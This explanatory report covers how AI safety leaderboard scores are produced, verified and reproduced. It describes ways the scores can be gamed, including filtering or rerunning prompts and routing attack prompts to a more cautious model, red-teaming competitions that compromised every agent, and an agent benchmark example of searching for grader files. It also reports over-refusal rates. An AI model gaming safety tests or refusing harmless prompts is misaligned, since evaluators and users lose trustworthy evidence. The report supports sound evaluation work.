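# Self-Reported Results and Verification on AI Safety Leaderboards

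## What is an AI safety leaderboard, and who produces its scores?

An AI safety leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI systems by their scores on tests of harmful behaviour, honesty or resistance to attack. People who build products on someone else's model use these tables as a rough guide when choosing one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists boards for toxic language, hallucination (fluent but false statements), resistance to hostile prompts and the conduct of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Some boards cover companies rather than models. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) points out that the Future of Life Institute evaluates companies on their safety practices.

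Some scores come from the organisation that hosts the leaderboard, and others come from the developers whose systems appear on it. A score is a self-reported, or first-party, result if a developer produces and publishes it about its own system, and a third-party result if it comes from anyone else.

### From test item to rank

A leaderboard is based on at least one benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. AdvBench, a widely cited safety benchmark, contains 520 harmful requests. Software called a harness gives the model the items and any tools it needs, then records its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls each attempt at an item a trial and runs several because a model's output varies between runs.

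In mathematics, the harness can compare the answer with a key. A request for a phishing email has no correct answer, so the score depends on whether the reply helps the requester. A safety benchmark therefore needs a judge, which can be a person, a rule or another model, to decide whether a response counts as harmful.

The usual headline number is the attack success rate, the share of attempts to elicit forbidden behaviour that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that the name is misleading because many studies count goals instead of attempts. If one of fifty attempts to get a phishing email written succeeds, such a study records one goal met out of one, or 100%. Other testers count every attempt. The AI security company Gray Swan, for example, divides successful attacks by conversations on its *Agent Red-Teaming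 Leaderboard*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode ranks first there, with 1,636 successful attacks in 112,513 conversations, or 1.45%. Yet in each of the four waves of the competition behind the leaderboard, at least one participant got the model to commit every forbidden behaviour on the list, so its rate counted by goal would be 100%.

### Four ways for a result to reach a board

A submitter can give a leaderboard's host a score, the model's outputs for scoring, or the model itself (or access to it). The host can also choose models and test them without any submission. Zhao, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *On the Workflows and Smells of Leaderboard Operations (LBOps)*, examined 1,045 leaderboards and found that 62% took in ready-made scores, 9% scored outputs that others sent, and 41% ran the models centrally. These percentages overlap because some boards do more than one of these.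 Of the 644 boards that took in ready-made scores, 564 were on a single website, Papers With Code, which let any registered user add, edit or delete entries. Elsewhere, only about one board in six took in ready-made scores. The sample covers leaderboards of every sort, not safety boards in particular.

Accepting finished scores takes a leaderboard's host the least work but also gives it the least evidence. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025) notes that some boards let users report their own metrics. The leaderboard in *DATE-LM* (2025), which ranks methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training data rather than models by their safety, is more careful than many. Its submission form rejects errors such as negative metrics, asks for the underlying output file, and passes the entry to a maintainer for review. A plausible made-up score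 would still get past the form, so only the reviewer could catch it. When a host receives only a number, the submitter could have mistyped it, made it up, picked the best of ten runs or used a lenient judge. Scores can also be mislabelled by honest mistake. Zhao and colleagues list a board that presented scores as "0-shot", meaning without worked examples in the prompt, when the testers had supplied ten. Some boards add a "verified" label after a check, though hosts mean different things by the word.

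If the submitter sends the model's answers, the host can score them, which prevents the submitter from using a lenient judge or making arithmetic errors. But the host still can't tell where the answers came from. A submitter could rerun each prompt until the model refused, or put a filter in front of the model that the public product lacks. Answers are also much easier to fake on a safety test than on a capability test, because a submitter can paste in a stock refusal but would have to solve a hard mathematics problem to fake its solution. Zhao and colleagues suggest that hosts rerun a random subset of the prompts, which works only if the hosts have access to the model.

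If the host holds the model and runs the harness itself, the submitter cannot invent answers. The submitter could still have trained the model on the test items, if those are public, or sent a version that customers never receive. A host that only has access through the developer's servers sees the responses but cannot inspect what produced them.

The Secure Learning Lab, a university research group, runs the LLM Safety Leaderboard on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The leaderboard uses the benchmark from *DecodingTrust* (2023), which covers eight topics, including toxicity, stereotypes, privacy and fairness. According to *New Leaderboards Rank Safety, More*, users and developers can submit open models, while Hugging Face generally selects the closed ones. The leaderboard is still online but was last updated on 22 November 2024, which suggests that nobody is actively maintaining it.

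The hosts of many of the best-known safety boards pick and test the models themselves instead of taking ordinary submissions. For Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness* board, ten full-time red teamers (people whose job is to provoke a system into misbehaving) wrote most of the 1,000 prompts from scratch, without a particular model in mind. The same team judged the replies of eight models, and three specialists had to agree before a reply counted as highly harmful. Scale marked that board as deprecated in January 2025. Its newer board, *Fortress*, tests models with requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, uses three AI models as judges, and includes models from 2026. FAR.AI also picks and tests the models for its board, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) announced in July 2026.

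Gray Swan's public board ranks 22 models that outsiders attacked for prize money in March and April 2025. Seven of them are listed under code names such as "Model Spica", so a reader cannot tell whose systems they are. The newest model on the board dates from April 2025, although the company calls the board live. Newer results appear in Gray Swan's *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, which reports a later competition on 13 models. The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* describes a plan to keep the best attacks from the March and April competition as a private leaderboard.

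When a leaderboard's host runs the tests, the developer can't invent a score, but it still controls the service that the host queries and may have trained on similar prompts. Most of the remaining risk comes from the host's own choices. For example, Scale disclosed that its red teamers had trained mainly on three models, two of which it then ranked, and that this could have helped or hurt those models.

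Self-reported safety results reach the public mostly through open boards, research papers and system cards, the reports that developers publish with a new model. Developers' reports often give too little data for readers to check the results. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one result with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even exact counts can omit the rate that matters most to users, which is the share of replies that are harmful. Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reports four flagged prompts out of 328, but Anthropic sampled five replies to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those replies were harmful.

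### How to read a score

Suppose a leaderboard lists a model as giving unsafe responses to 2% of 1,000 prompts. Another 1,000 prompts of the same kind would have given a slightly different count. The standard error, the typical size of that chance variation, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a rate p on n independent prompts. In this case it is √(0.02 × 0.98/1,000), or about 0.44 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 1.1% to 2.9%.

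On Scale's retired board, GPT-4 Turbo Preview produced 20 violations in 1,000 prompts, which Scale printed as 20 ± 11. (The margin is wider than the ±9 from the formula, but it fits the upper side of an exact interval, which is lopsided for small counts.) Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 8 violations and Claude 3.5 Sonnet came fifth with 16. If the two counts are independent, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, less than the usual threshold of two, so the order of the top five could be luck.

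When a test finds no failures, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that 200 harmless replies prove a model never fails. It is more useful to calculate how high the true failure rate could plausibly be. A model with true failure rate p has a probability of (1 − p)ⁿ of showing no failures in n independent trials. Setting that probability to 5% with n = 200 gives p ≈ 1.5%. Statisticians approximate this limit as 3/n, which they call the rule of three. A model with a 1.5% failure rate would therefore show no failures in about one in twenty such tests, but would give 1,500 harmful replies a day on a service that receives 100,000 such requests daily.

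*Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning against concluding that a risk is zero after observing zero events to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Kaur applies the same bound to AdvBench and finds that zero failures in 520 prompts is consistent with a true failure rate as high as 0.57%, or about one in 174.

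These figures also assume that the prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce families of prompts by rewording a template. If 200 prompts come in families of ten, and replies within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction divides the sample size by 1.9, so the 200 prompts carry about as much information as 105 independent ones.

### Why a good safety score is hard to check

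A high score on a mathematics test is hard to get by accident. If the test software garbles the questions or cuts the answers short, the score falls, and the developer has good reason to look for the fault. On a safety test, the same faults tend to improve the score, because a garbled prompt draws a harmless reply and an empty reply contains nothing objectionable. A model can therefore show no failures, the best possible safety result, because the test was weak.

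Judges also introduce errors into the scores. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate of the attacks, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. A judge that misses half the harmful replies and flags no harmless ones would report a true success rate of 4% as 2%. Errors can also make a model look less safe than it is, and a judge with the same overall accuracy on two models can still score them differently. In one example, the judge is 80% accurate on each of two models whose true rate is 50%, but their expected scores are 46% and 60%.

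Weak prompts are the more familiar problem. HarmBench, another safety benchmark, wrapped harmful requests in 16 attack methods, but Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard sends the requests plainly. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* entry for the HELM results marks the test as saturated, meaning it no longer separates the leading models well. A model that reliably refuses plain requests can still comply with disguised ones. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a speaker on Gray Swan's competitions argues that fixed tests give a false sense of security because their attacks never adapt to the model. Gray Swan has a commercial interest in this claim, but its later competition supports it, because successful attacks continued at a roughly constant rate. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government's AI standards centre, confirms that participants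 successfully attacked all 13 models at least once.

A model can also reach a perfect safety score by refusing everything. Scale guards against this on Fortress by pairing each hostile prompt with a harmless one on a similar topic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a lower risk score than OpenAI's o3 (12.96 against 16.01), but it refused 21% of the harmless prompts, while o3 refused 7%.

Clean results still have some value, and Kaur argues against critics who come close to denying it. A model that produces a harm in 1% of its replies has only a 0.5% chance of getting through 520 independent prompts without showing it. For a harm that appears in one reply in 10,000, that chance is 95%, so a clean result means very little.

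How much a clean result says about a model's safety depends on how differently the test treats acceptable and unsafe models. Let q₁ be the probability that one trial draws harm from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable one. After n clean trials, the odds that the model is unsafe change by a factor of ((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))ⁿ. If an attack campaign with q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1 fails once, those odds fall to a ninth of their previous value. A test that succeeds 1% of the time against either kind of model leaves the odds unchanged, however many clean trials the tester runs.

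Measuring q₁ requires a positive control, a model that the testers know is unsafe and that a working test should flag. Kaur writes that developers routinely build such models, but that almost none publish how often their tests flag them. Without that figure, an outsider who sees a column of zeros cannot tell whether the model is safe or the test is weak.

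## What does a "verified" result certify?

Leaderboard hosts call results "verified" after very different checks. Some hosts run the whole test themselves, while others read the submitter's logs or only confirm that the numbers came from the developer's own account. A check may confirm only one of the things that a reader of a safety score takes on trust: who produced the score, which model they tested, what code and test items they used, and whether the test has much to do with harm.

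### How a score gets a badge on Hugging Face

In February 2026, Hugging Face launched a system that lets model owners and outsiders post results in a common format. The launch post, *Community Evals* (2026), says the company did this because model cards, papers and evaluation sites often report different scores for the same model. The first benchmarks measured capability, but the same rules apply to safety benchmarks.

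A score starts as a short text file in the model's repository, the online folder that holds its weights and documentation. The file must name the benchmark and the task within it, and give the value. The date, dataset version, a link to evidence and notes on the set-up are optional. The format does not include a unit. Hugging Face's documentation for the system, *Evaluation Results*, gives example scores of 20.90 and 0.412, apparently a percentage and a fraction. Hugging Face copies each score to the model's page and to the benchmark's leaderboard.

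The model's owner can add the file directly. Anyone else has to open a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or close. While the request is open, the score appears publicly with a "community" badge. Closing the request removes the score. If the owner accepts it, the score stays but should lose the badge, because Hugging Face defines community results as those from requests the owner has not accepted. Readers therefore can't tell from the badges alone who first measured a score, although the version history records who added or changed it, and when (InfoQ, 2026).

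Because a model's owner can close requests, a high attack success rate measured by an outsider stays on the model's page only as long as the owner allows it. The benchmark's maintainers can also hide a model whose results they dispute, which removes the model from the ranking and its results for that benchmark from its public page.

A result gets the "verified" badge only if its file contains a valid token. Hugging Face issues the token only if the test ran on HF Jobs, its service for renting machines, using Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK AI Security Institute. The documentation describes the token as cryptographic proof of an "auditable evaluation" but does not explain how it is tied to the score, the model's weights or the dataset version, which is an optional entry.

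The badge is therefore good evidence of where a test ran and which harness ran it, but weaker evidence of everything else. A developer can start the job itself, run it several times and publish the best result, or train on the test items beforehand. The launch post acknowledges that the system will not stop anyone from training on test sets.

Some descriptions of the badge go beyond its documented conditions. According to Hugging Face's launch post, verified badges prove that results can be reproduced. EvalEval, a coalition of AI evaluation researchers, describes the badge as meaning "independently verified". A recorded run is easier to repeat, but someone still has to repeat it to show that the result can be reproduced, and the conditions do not require anyone independent of the developer to start the run.

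A verified result can also depend on a judge model that Hugging Face doesn't control. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, the registered configuration specifies OpenAI's o3-mini to grade the answers. The harness runs on Hugging Face's machines, but OpenAI hosts the judge. If OpenAI changed or withdrew that model, the same code could give a different score or none at all. Many safety benchmarks also use a model as judge, so a badge of this kind would leave the same uncertainty about their scores.

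### No verified rows among 1,108

None of the scores on Hugging Face's official leaderboards had the "verified" badge on 22 October 2026, according to a check by the South Korean AI company VIDRAFT reported in *Leaderboards de IA en Hugging Face* (Blanco, 2026). The company looked at the "verified" field in 1,108 rows from 102 organisations on 44 boards. Another five benchmarks had official status but no scores yet.

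The count comes from a post on the developer site dev.to by VIDRAFT, whose models led 11 of the 44 boards. On its website, VIDRAFT (2026) calls the exercise a self-audit and says it is not third-party verification. The figure is still credible because anyone can repeat the count through a public interface without logging in, and a company at the top of 11 boards has little to gain from announcing that nobody has verified its scores.

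In VIDRAFT's favour, the audit found that all 11 of its leading rows had notes on how it ran the test, compared with 17 of the 33 leading rows from other organisations. But even a detailed note is only the submitter's account. Seven of VIDRAFT's rows cited its own model card as their source and four cited the benchmark's pages, and neither kind of link establishes who ran the test. VIDRAFT's website also describes a June 2026 ranking on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, as "HuggingFace certified". Hugging Face approves benchmarks for its official list, but that approval does not cover the scores people submit.

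An empty column doesn't mean that the scores are wrong. The feature is still in beta, and a developer that has already tested a model elsewhere would have to pay to test it again. The rules may also exclude some boards, because the badge's condition as written requires Inspect. Hugging Face now lets each benchmark name one framework, which can be something other than Inspect. In its documentation, the example for the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, uses a framework called MathArena, so its results could not meet the condition.

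Verification would not have settled the closest rankings. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with 12,032 questions, VIDRAFT scored 88.12% and its nearest rival, MiniMax-M2.1, scored 88.00%. Blanco compares this lead of 0.12 points with a standard error of about 0.42 points, which is more than three times as large. The formula for a single score gives a standard error of about 0.30 points for each model, and the standard error of the difference between two independent scores is √(0.30² + 0.30²), or about 0.42.

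The two scores are not independent, because both models answered the same questions. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, and it can detect smaller differences. With m such questions, the standard error of VIDRAFT's lead of about 14 questions would be about √m questions, so the lead would reach two standard errors only if m were about 50 or less. Each model missed more than 1,400 questions, so for m to be that small, they would have had to miss almost exactly the same ones, which is unlikely for models from different companies.

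A wider gap can be even weaker evidence if the test is short. VIDRAFT led GPQA by 0.94 points, but the version on that board has 198 questions, so the lead amounts to fewer than two questions. By the same method, the standard error of the difference is about 2.4 points.

VIDRAFT posted a score of 100 on AIME 2026 by running each problem 16 times and counting the most common answer. The model's average accuracy over single attempts was 98.75%, and the best rival's listed score was 97.70%. Even if a "verified" badge confirmed that the run took place, a reader could still be comparing a majority vote with an average.

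By 19 November VIDRAFT claimed first place on 16 official boards, including one about the safety of agents. That benchmark, safeagents judge bench, has 661 suspicious tool calls from real agent runs. The model under test has to name the kind of misbehaviour, such as searching for the grader's files instead of solving the task, and also has to recognise calls that are legitimate. VIDRAFT's model scored 0.599 and Cloudflare's came second with 0.563. (The measure, macro F1, balances missed cases against false alarms within each category, then averages the categories.)

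VIDRAFT ran this test itself, using the benchmark's official scoring code on a desktop machine, so the run could not qualify for Hugging Face's badge. VIDRAFT makes a product that blocks dangerous tool calls, and says it chose the benchmark because it is closely related to that product. A customer who saw "#1 on the official benchmark" could easily assume that someone other than VIDRAFT had produced the score, though none of this suggests that the score is false.

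### What other hosts check

Rerunning an entry gives much better evidence than reading a file about it. The Fast Gemma Challenge was a contest to make one of Google's open models run faster. It didn't test safety, but the organisers reran entries before marking them as verified, and this check decided who ranked first. SeaWolf-AI, an account that posts on VIDRAFT's behalf, reports a verified speed of 510.58 tokens (word fragments) per second. Other entrants had posted speeds above 535, but those runs failed verification because their changes had damaged the model's predictions beyond the contest's limit.

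Rerunning every result is expensive, so some hosts rerun only a sample. The maintainers of TabArena, a leaderboard for machine-learning methods that make predictions from tables of data, rerun a random sample of each submission's results. How well this deters cheating depends on how much of the submission is false. If a submitter invents the results on five of TabArena's 51 datasets and the maintainers rerun five at random, the chance of picking at least one invented result is 1 − C(46,5)/C(51,5), or about 42%, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Rerunning ten raises the chance to 68%. Any sample would catch a submitter who invented everything, provided that the maintainers could tell a false result from ordinary variation between runs.

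That condition is harder to meet on a safety test. If a model gives harmful replies to 2% of prompts, a rerun of 50 prompts has a 36% chance of finding no harmful replies. The maintainers would then see the same clean sample whether the submitter had honestly reported 2% or falsely reported zero.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, gives its "ARC Prize Verified" label only to scores from tests it runs itself, on puzzles it doesn't publish. Because the foundation runs the tests, submitters can't invent answers, and keeping the puzzles private makes it harder for developers to train on them. The tested model may still differ from the one customers later use.

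OpenAI's o3 is an example of that problem. In December 2024 the foundation measured a preview version at 75.7% on the first edition of its benchmark. OpenAI released a different model in April 2025, which the foundation measured at 53% on a medium setting. The two tests also allowed different amounts of computation, so the change of model does not account for the whole gap. Still, a buyer who relied on the December score would have relied on a test of a system that OpenAI never sold. On a safety board, the equivalent problem would be a developer testing a cautious preview and releasing a less cautious model.

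Other hosts check submitted records instead of running models. At MERA, a Russian-language benchmark whose tasks include hate speech and ethics, organisers review a submission's logs before publishing the result. Logs can reveal a changed prompt, missing items or answers that the software cut short. A reviewer who has only the logs cannot rule out that another model wrote the answers or that the submitter edited them.

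EvalEval's Evaluation Cards, a site that gathers published results for each model, displays a checkmark when the results were submitted through the organisation's own account. This helps protect against impostors, but it establishes only that the result is self-reported, so a developer's inflated score would get the checkmark as easily as an honest one. Readers used to blue ticks on social media may understand this, but those who have just come from a site where "verified" means "rerun" may assume that the result was rerun here too.

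*ALL Bench Leaderboard*, run by VIDRAFT, calls a score "cross-verified" when at least two independent sources confirm it. In one of its examples, the sources for a Claude Opus 4.6 score are Vellum, DataCamp and the model's developer, Anthropic. Vellum and DataCamp add evidence only if they ran the test themselves, since repeating a developer's figure adds no new measurement. Agreement between sources is most persuasive when each has published its own logs.

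A correct score for accuracy or speed is no evidence that a model is free of hidden harmful behaviour, and hosts seldom check whether a model is safe to download. *Exploiting Leaderboards* argues that hosts should redesign their evaluations to detect and filter out malicious models.

### Attestation from trusted hardware

All the checks so far rely on a person or an organisation being honest. A developer may refuse to give its weights to a leaderboard's host, and the host may refuse to give its test items to the developer. Cryptographers and hardware engineers have tried to build checks that work even when neither side trusts the other.

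One approach uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer designed so that even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. When a program starts there, the processor computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes. The processor then signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, producing a signed statement called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature and compare the hash with that of the published code.

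*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) applies this to AI benchmarks. The developer sends encrypted weights into the protected area and the auditor sends encrypted test items. The program inside decrypts both, runs the test and releases the score with an attestation. Neither party sees what the other sent. Users can later ask for an attestation that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit, which would have exposed the difference between the two versions of o3.

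Their prototype ran benchmarks on the version of Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, that has 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). It was slow because it used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, which does not give programs access to the graphics processors that normally run large models. Newer hardware largely removes this limitation. Nvidia's H100 graphics processors have a protected mode, and Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries to language models and close to zero for large models and long texts. A slowdown that small is not a serious objection to attested safety tests.

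A better objection is that the hardware may not be secure. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) put a device between the processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000, and extracted the secret keys that sign attestations. An attacker with such a key can sign an attestation for a program that never ran in the protected area. The researchers broke protected environments from Intel and AMD, and used the stolen keys to undermine Nvidia's. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a developer has when it tests a model in its own data centre. An attestation is therefore more convincing if the machine belongs to a third party.

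Attestation is also only useful if someone has read the code. The hash confirms that a particular program ran. If that program mistakenly drops half of each prompt, the attestation for the resulting score is still valid.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof offers similar assurance without relying on a chip manufacturer. It lets one party convince another that a computation gave a stated result while keeping some inputs secret (for a benchmark, the model's weights).

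South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built such a system. (A zkSNARK is a type of zero-knowledge proof that is short and quick to check.) The developer first publishes a commitment c, a cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the weights w without revealing them. It then converts the model into a large set of equations. For each test item xᵢ and output yᵢ, it proves that it knows weights that satisfy two conditions:

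c = Commit(w) and yᵢ = f(w, xᵢ),

where f is the computation that the model performs. The proofs establish that one fixed set of weights produced all of the outputs, and the developer can combine them into a proof of the final score. As with attestation, a customer can later ask for a proof that a reply came from weights with the same fingerprint.

The difficulty is that proving a computation takes far more work than doing it. South and colleagues demonstrated their method on small models, including a small language model. The equations also use whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's arithmetic, and the model in the proof can differ slightly from the one customers use.

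Others soon proved runs of larger models. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) did so for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. *zkGPT* (Qu et al., 2025) needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. These are large improvements, but at 15 minutes per prompt, the 520 requests in AdvBench would take 130 hours on one such system, and many current models are far larger. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the model in *zkLLM*, although it uses only some of them for each token.

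Safety tests can take more work to verify than mathematics tests. Comparing a mathematics answer with a key takes a few equations, but the judge that scores safety replies is often a large model itself. If the developer publishes the replies, anyone can run the judge on them, so the developer doesn't need to prove the judging. If the replies contain dangerous instructions and have to stay secret, the developer must prove the judge's computation too, which could double the work or more.

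The choice between the two technologies depends on whom the reader distrusts. Attestation requires little enough computation to use on large models today, but it fails if someone extracts a key from the hardware. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't have this weakness, but for now it suits only small models or a few sampled replies from a larger one.

### Is the API serving the model that the developer named?

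Most outsiders test a commercial model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the provider's servers. They see only the replies and a model name. The provider could be running a compressed or older version, or a different model, under that name, which would undermine even a carefully run third-party test.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use a statistical test to check whether an API is serving the model it claims to. The tester sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares the two sets of replies. If they differ by more than chance would produce, the API is serving something else. Of the 31 services they tested that offered Meta's Llama models, 11 gave replies with a different distribution from that of Meta's released weights. With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%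 in their trials, so it typically caught an altered model about three times in four.

A difference does not prove fraud, since a provider might have compressed the model to save money or made a software mistake. But the reason hardly matters for a safety score, because a compressed model can respond to attacks differently from the original.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried such methods against providers that hide the substitution. They found that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting subtle changes, such as compression, and providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. If a provider sends a fraction f of requests to the substitute, the distance between the API's replies and the true model's replies shrinks to f times what it would be under complete substitution, so the number of replies a tester needs grows roughly as 1/f².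 Detecting a substitution in 10% of requests therefore takes about 100 times as many replies as detecting a complete one.

A provider could also recognise benchmark prompts and send those to the genuine model, which no amount of benchmark data would reveal. On a safety board, a developer could similarly send known attack prompts to a more cautious model. Testers can make this harder by using new prompts and ordinary customer accounts.

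Cai and colleagues got better results from log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next token. These reveal small changes that a few replies don't, but many providers don't release them. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a compact record of the model's internal calculations, which the provider supplies at 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same weights can repeat the calculations and compare the records. In the paper's experiments, this caught every change of model, prompt or numerical precision.

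These methods need a trusted copy of the model for comparison, so they work best for open models. An outsider can detect a change in a closed model by comparing this month's replies with last month's, but cannot establish which version the developer tested for its system card. The developer would have to provide attestations or proofs, or give an auditor the weights, to establish that.

The table shows how far each check covers the things a reader of a safety score has to trust. "Partly" means the check covers only a sample or leaves room for a substitution. The last column has no "yes" because a test with weak prompts or a lenient judge can pass any of these checks.

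| Check | Who submitted? | Which model? | Which code? | Which items? | Does the test measure safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face "verified" badge | No; the version history records the account | Not specified | Yes, the harness | Partly; the dataset version is optional | No |
| Evaluation Cards checkmark | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| MERA log review | No | No | Partly | Yes, if the logs are genuine | No |
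| TabArena sample rerun | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| ARC Prize Verified | Yes; the host produces the score | Partly; the version served that day | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attestation from trusted hardware | No | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure | Yes, if the hardware is secure | No |
| Zero-knowledge proof | No | Yes, up to rounding | Yes, for the steps in the proof | Yes | No |
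| Model-identity test on an API | No | Partly | No | No | No |

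## Can published scores be reproduced?

Verifying who ran a test, or where, does not show whether anyone else would get the same result. Researchers use "reproducible" in at least three senses. It can mean that an outsider can repeat the run with the same model, code and test items. It can also mean that an outsider can write new test software from the published description and get a similar score, or that the conclusion (for example, that one model resists attacks better than another) holds on new test items.

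A score can pass some of these checks and fail others. Suppose a harness cuts off every reply after 20 tokens, before the harmful part of an answer begins. Anyone who repeats the run will get the same low attack success rate, but someone who writes a new harness without the cutoff will get a higher one. A model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in a test will score well with either harness but may still comply with new ones.

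Repeating a run rarely gives identical replies. A model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each token. Even at temperature zero, replies can vary because small rounding differences depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues (2025) sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies.

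Comparing a rerun with a published score requires a margin of error. If a developer reports unsafe replies to 2% of 1,000 prompts and a rerun finds 3%, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.7 percentage points, so the one-point gap is too small to show that either figure is wrong.

### Earlier studies of machine learning

The best-known reproduction studies cover machine learning in general, so they don't provide a failure rate for safety leaderboards, but they show how reproduction can fail in each of the three senses.

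In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to implement the methods of 255 papers without using their authors' code. Raff counted a paper as reproduced if the new code confirmed at least 75% of its claims, and succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%. When Raff wrote to authors with questions, the success rate was 85% for those who replied and 4% for those who did not. This suggests many papers lacked details that only their authors could supply, although authors may also be more willing to answer when their work is sound. Raff's own mistakes could have caused some failures.

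Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, used the original authors' code and data to try to reproduce 18 neural-network methods for recommending products, films and the like, all from leading conferences. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and older, simpler methods, carefully tuned, often beat six of those. The published scores for those six were repeatable, but the methods mostly weren't the advance they were claimed to be.

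An exact rerun can also repeat an error. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science*, studied data leakage, in which a model is trained with information it should not have, such as the test answers. They gathered reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. In their own case study, complex models had appeared to predict civil wars much better than a standard statistical method, but the advantage disappeared once they corrected the errors. Rerunning the original code would have reproduced the inflated scores. The 294 papers are known cases, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all papers has the problem.

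Language models brought further difficulties. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) draws on three years of evaluating them. It lists models' sensitivity to the test set-up and a lack of transparency among the main problems.

### Most published scores lack basic settings

The largest recent audit of published scores comes from EvalEval, the coalition behind the Evaluation Cards site. Hugging Face, the University of Edinburgh and the research group EleutherAI host the coalition, according to EvalEval's *Introducing Evaluation Cards*. The coalition's database, Every Eval Ever, collects results from leaderboards, harness logs and direct submissions. Both developers and third parties can contribute.

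*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 102,000 results from this database, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks in safety, mathematics, coding and many other subjects. It grouped the results into 50,461 entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric, and checked whether each entry included the basic settings needed to rerun it. For an ordinary test, these were only the temperature and the maximum length of a reply. For a test of agents, they also included the harness, the plan of the run and any limits on it, such as a time limit.

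At least one of these settings was missing from 96.5% of the entries. The maximum reply length was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every entry for an agentic benchmark lacked both the plan and the limits.

An entry that includes every required setting may still be impossible to rerun, because the short list of requirements omits the judge and the number of attempts. Both matter a great deal on a safety test. For example, an attack that works on 5% of attempts has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of working at least once in ten attempts. A tester could report the 40% without mentioning the ten attempts, and the entry would still meet the requirements.

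The database had results from both the developer and a third party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. On average, third parties had filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and developers 0.0%. Both figures are low, but the developers' is more surprising because they know their own settings and could easily publish them.

A setting left blank in the database may still have been published. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model, for example, gives a temperature of 0.6 and a limit of 32,768 tokens for its capability tests. Software that collects only the scores from such a report would leave both fields blank. Reuel and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources, but this is true only if their own software collects everything the sources disclose. One of their sample records, for GPT-4o on a Stanford HELM leaderboard,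 lists the harness version as "unknown", although Stanford publishes HELM's prompts and raw replies. Some of the missing 96.5% may therefore be available in the original sources.

The same problem affects another of the audit's headline figures. Reuel and colleagues listed 28 fields that should document a benchmark, including its purpose and known limitations, and found that the median benchmark had 10.7% of them, or about three. But the site gets much of this information from summaries that another tool writes automatically, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, those with a summary had 93% of the fields and the rest had 11%. Two-thirds of all the benchmarks had no summary, so the median had to come from that group, and it mainly reflects how many benchmarks the tool has summarized so far.

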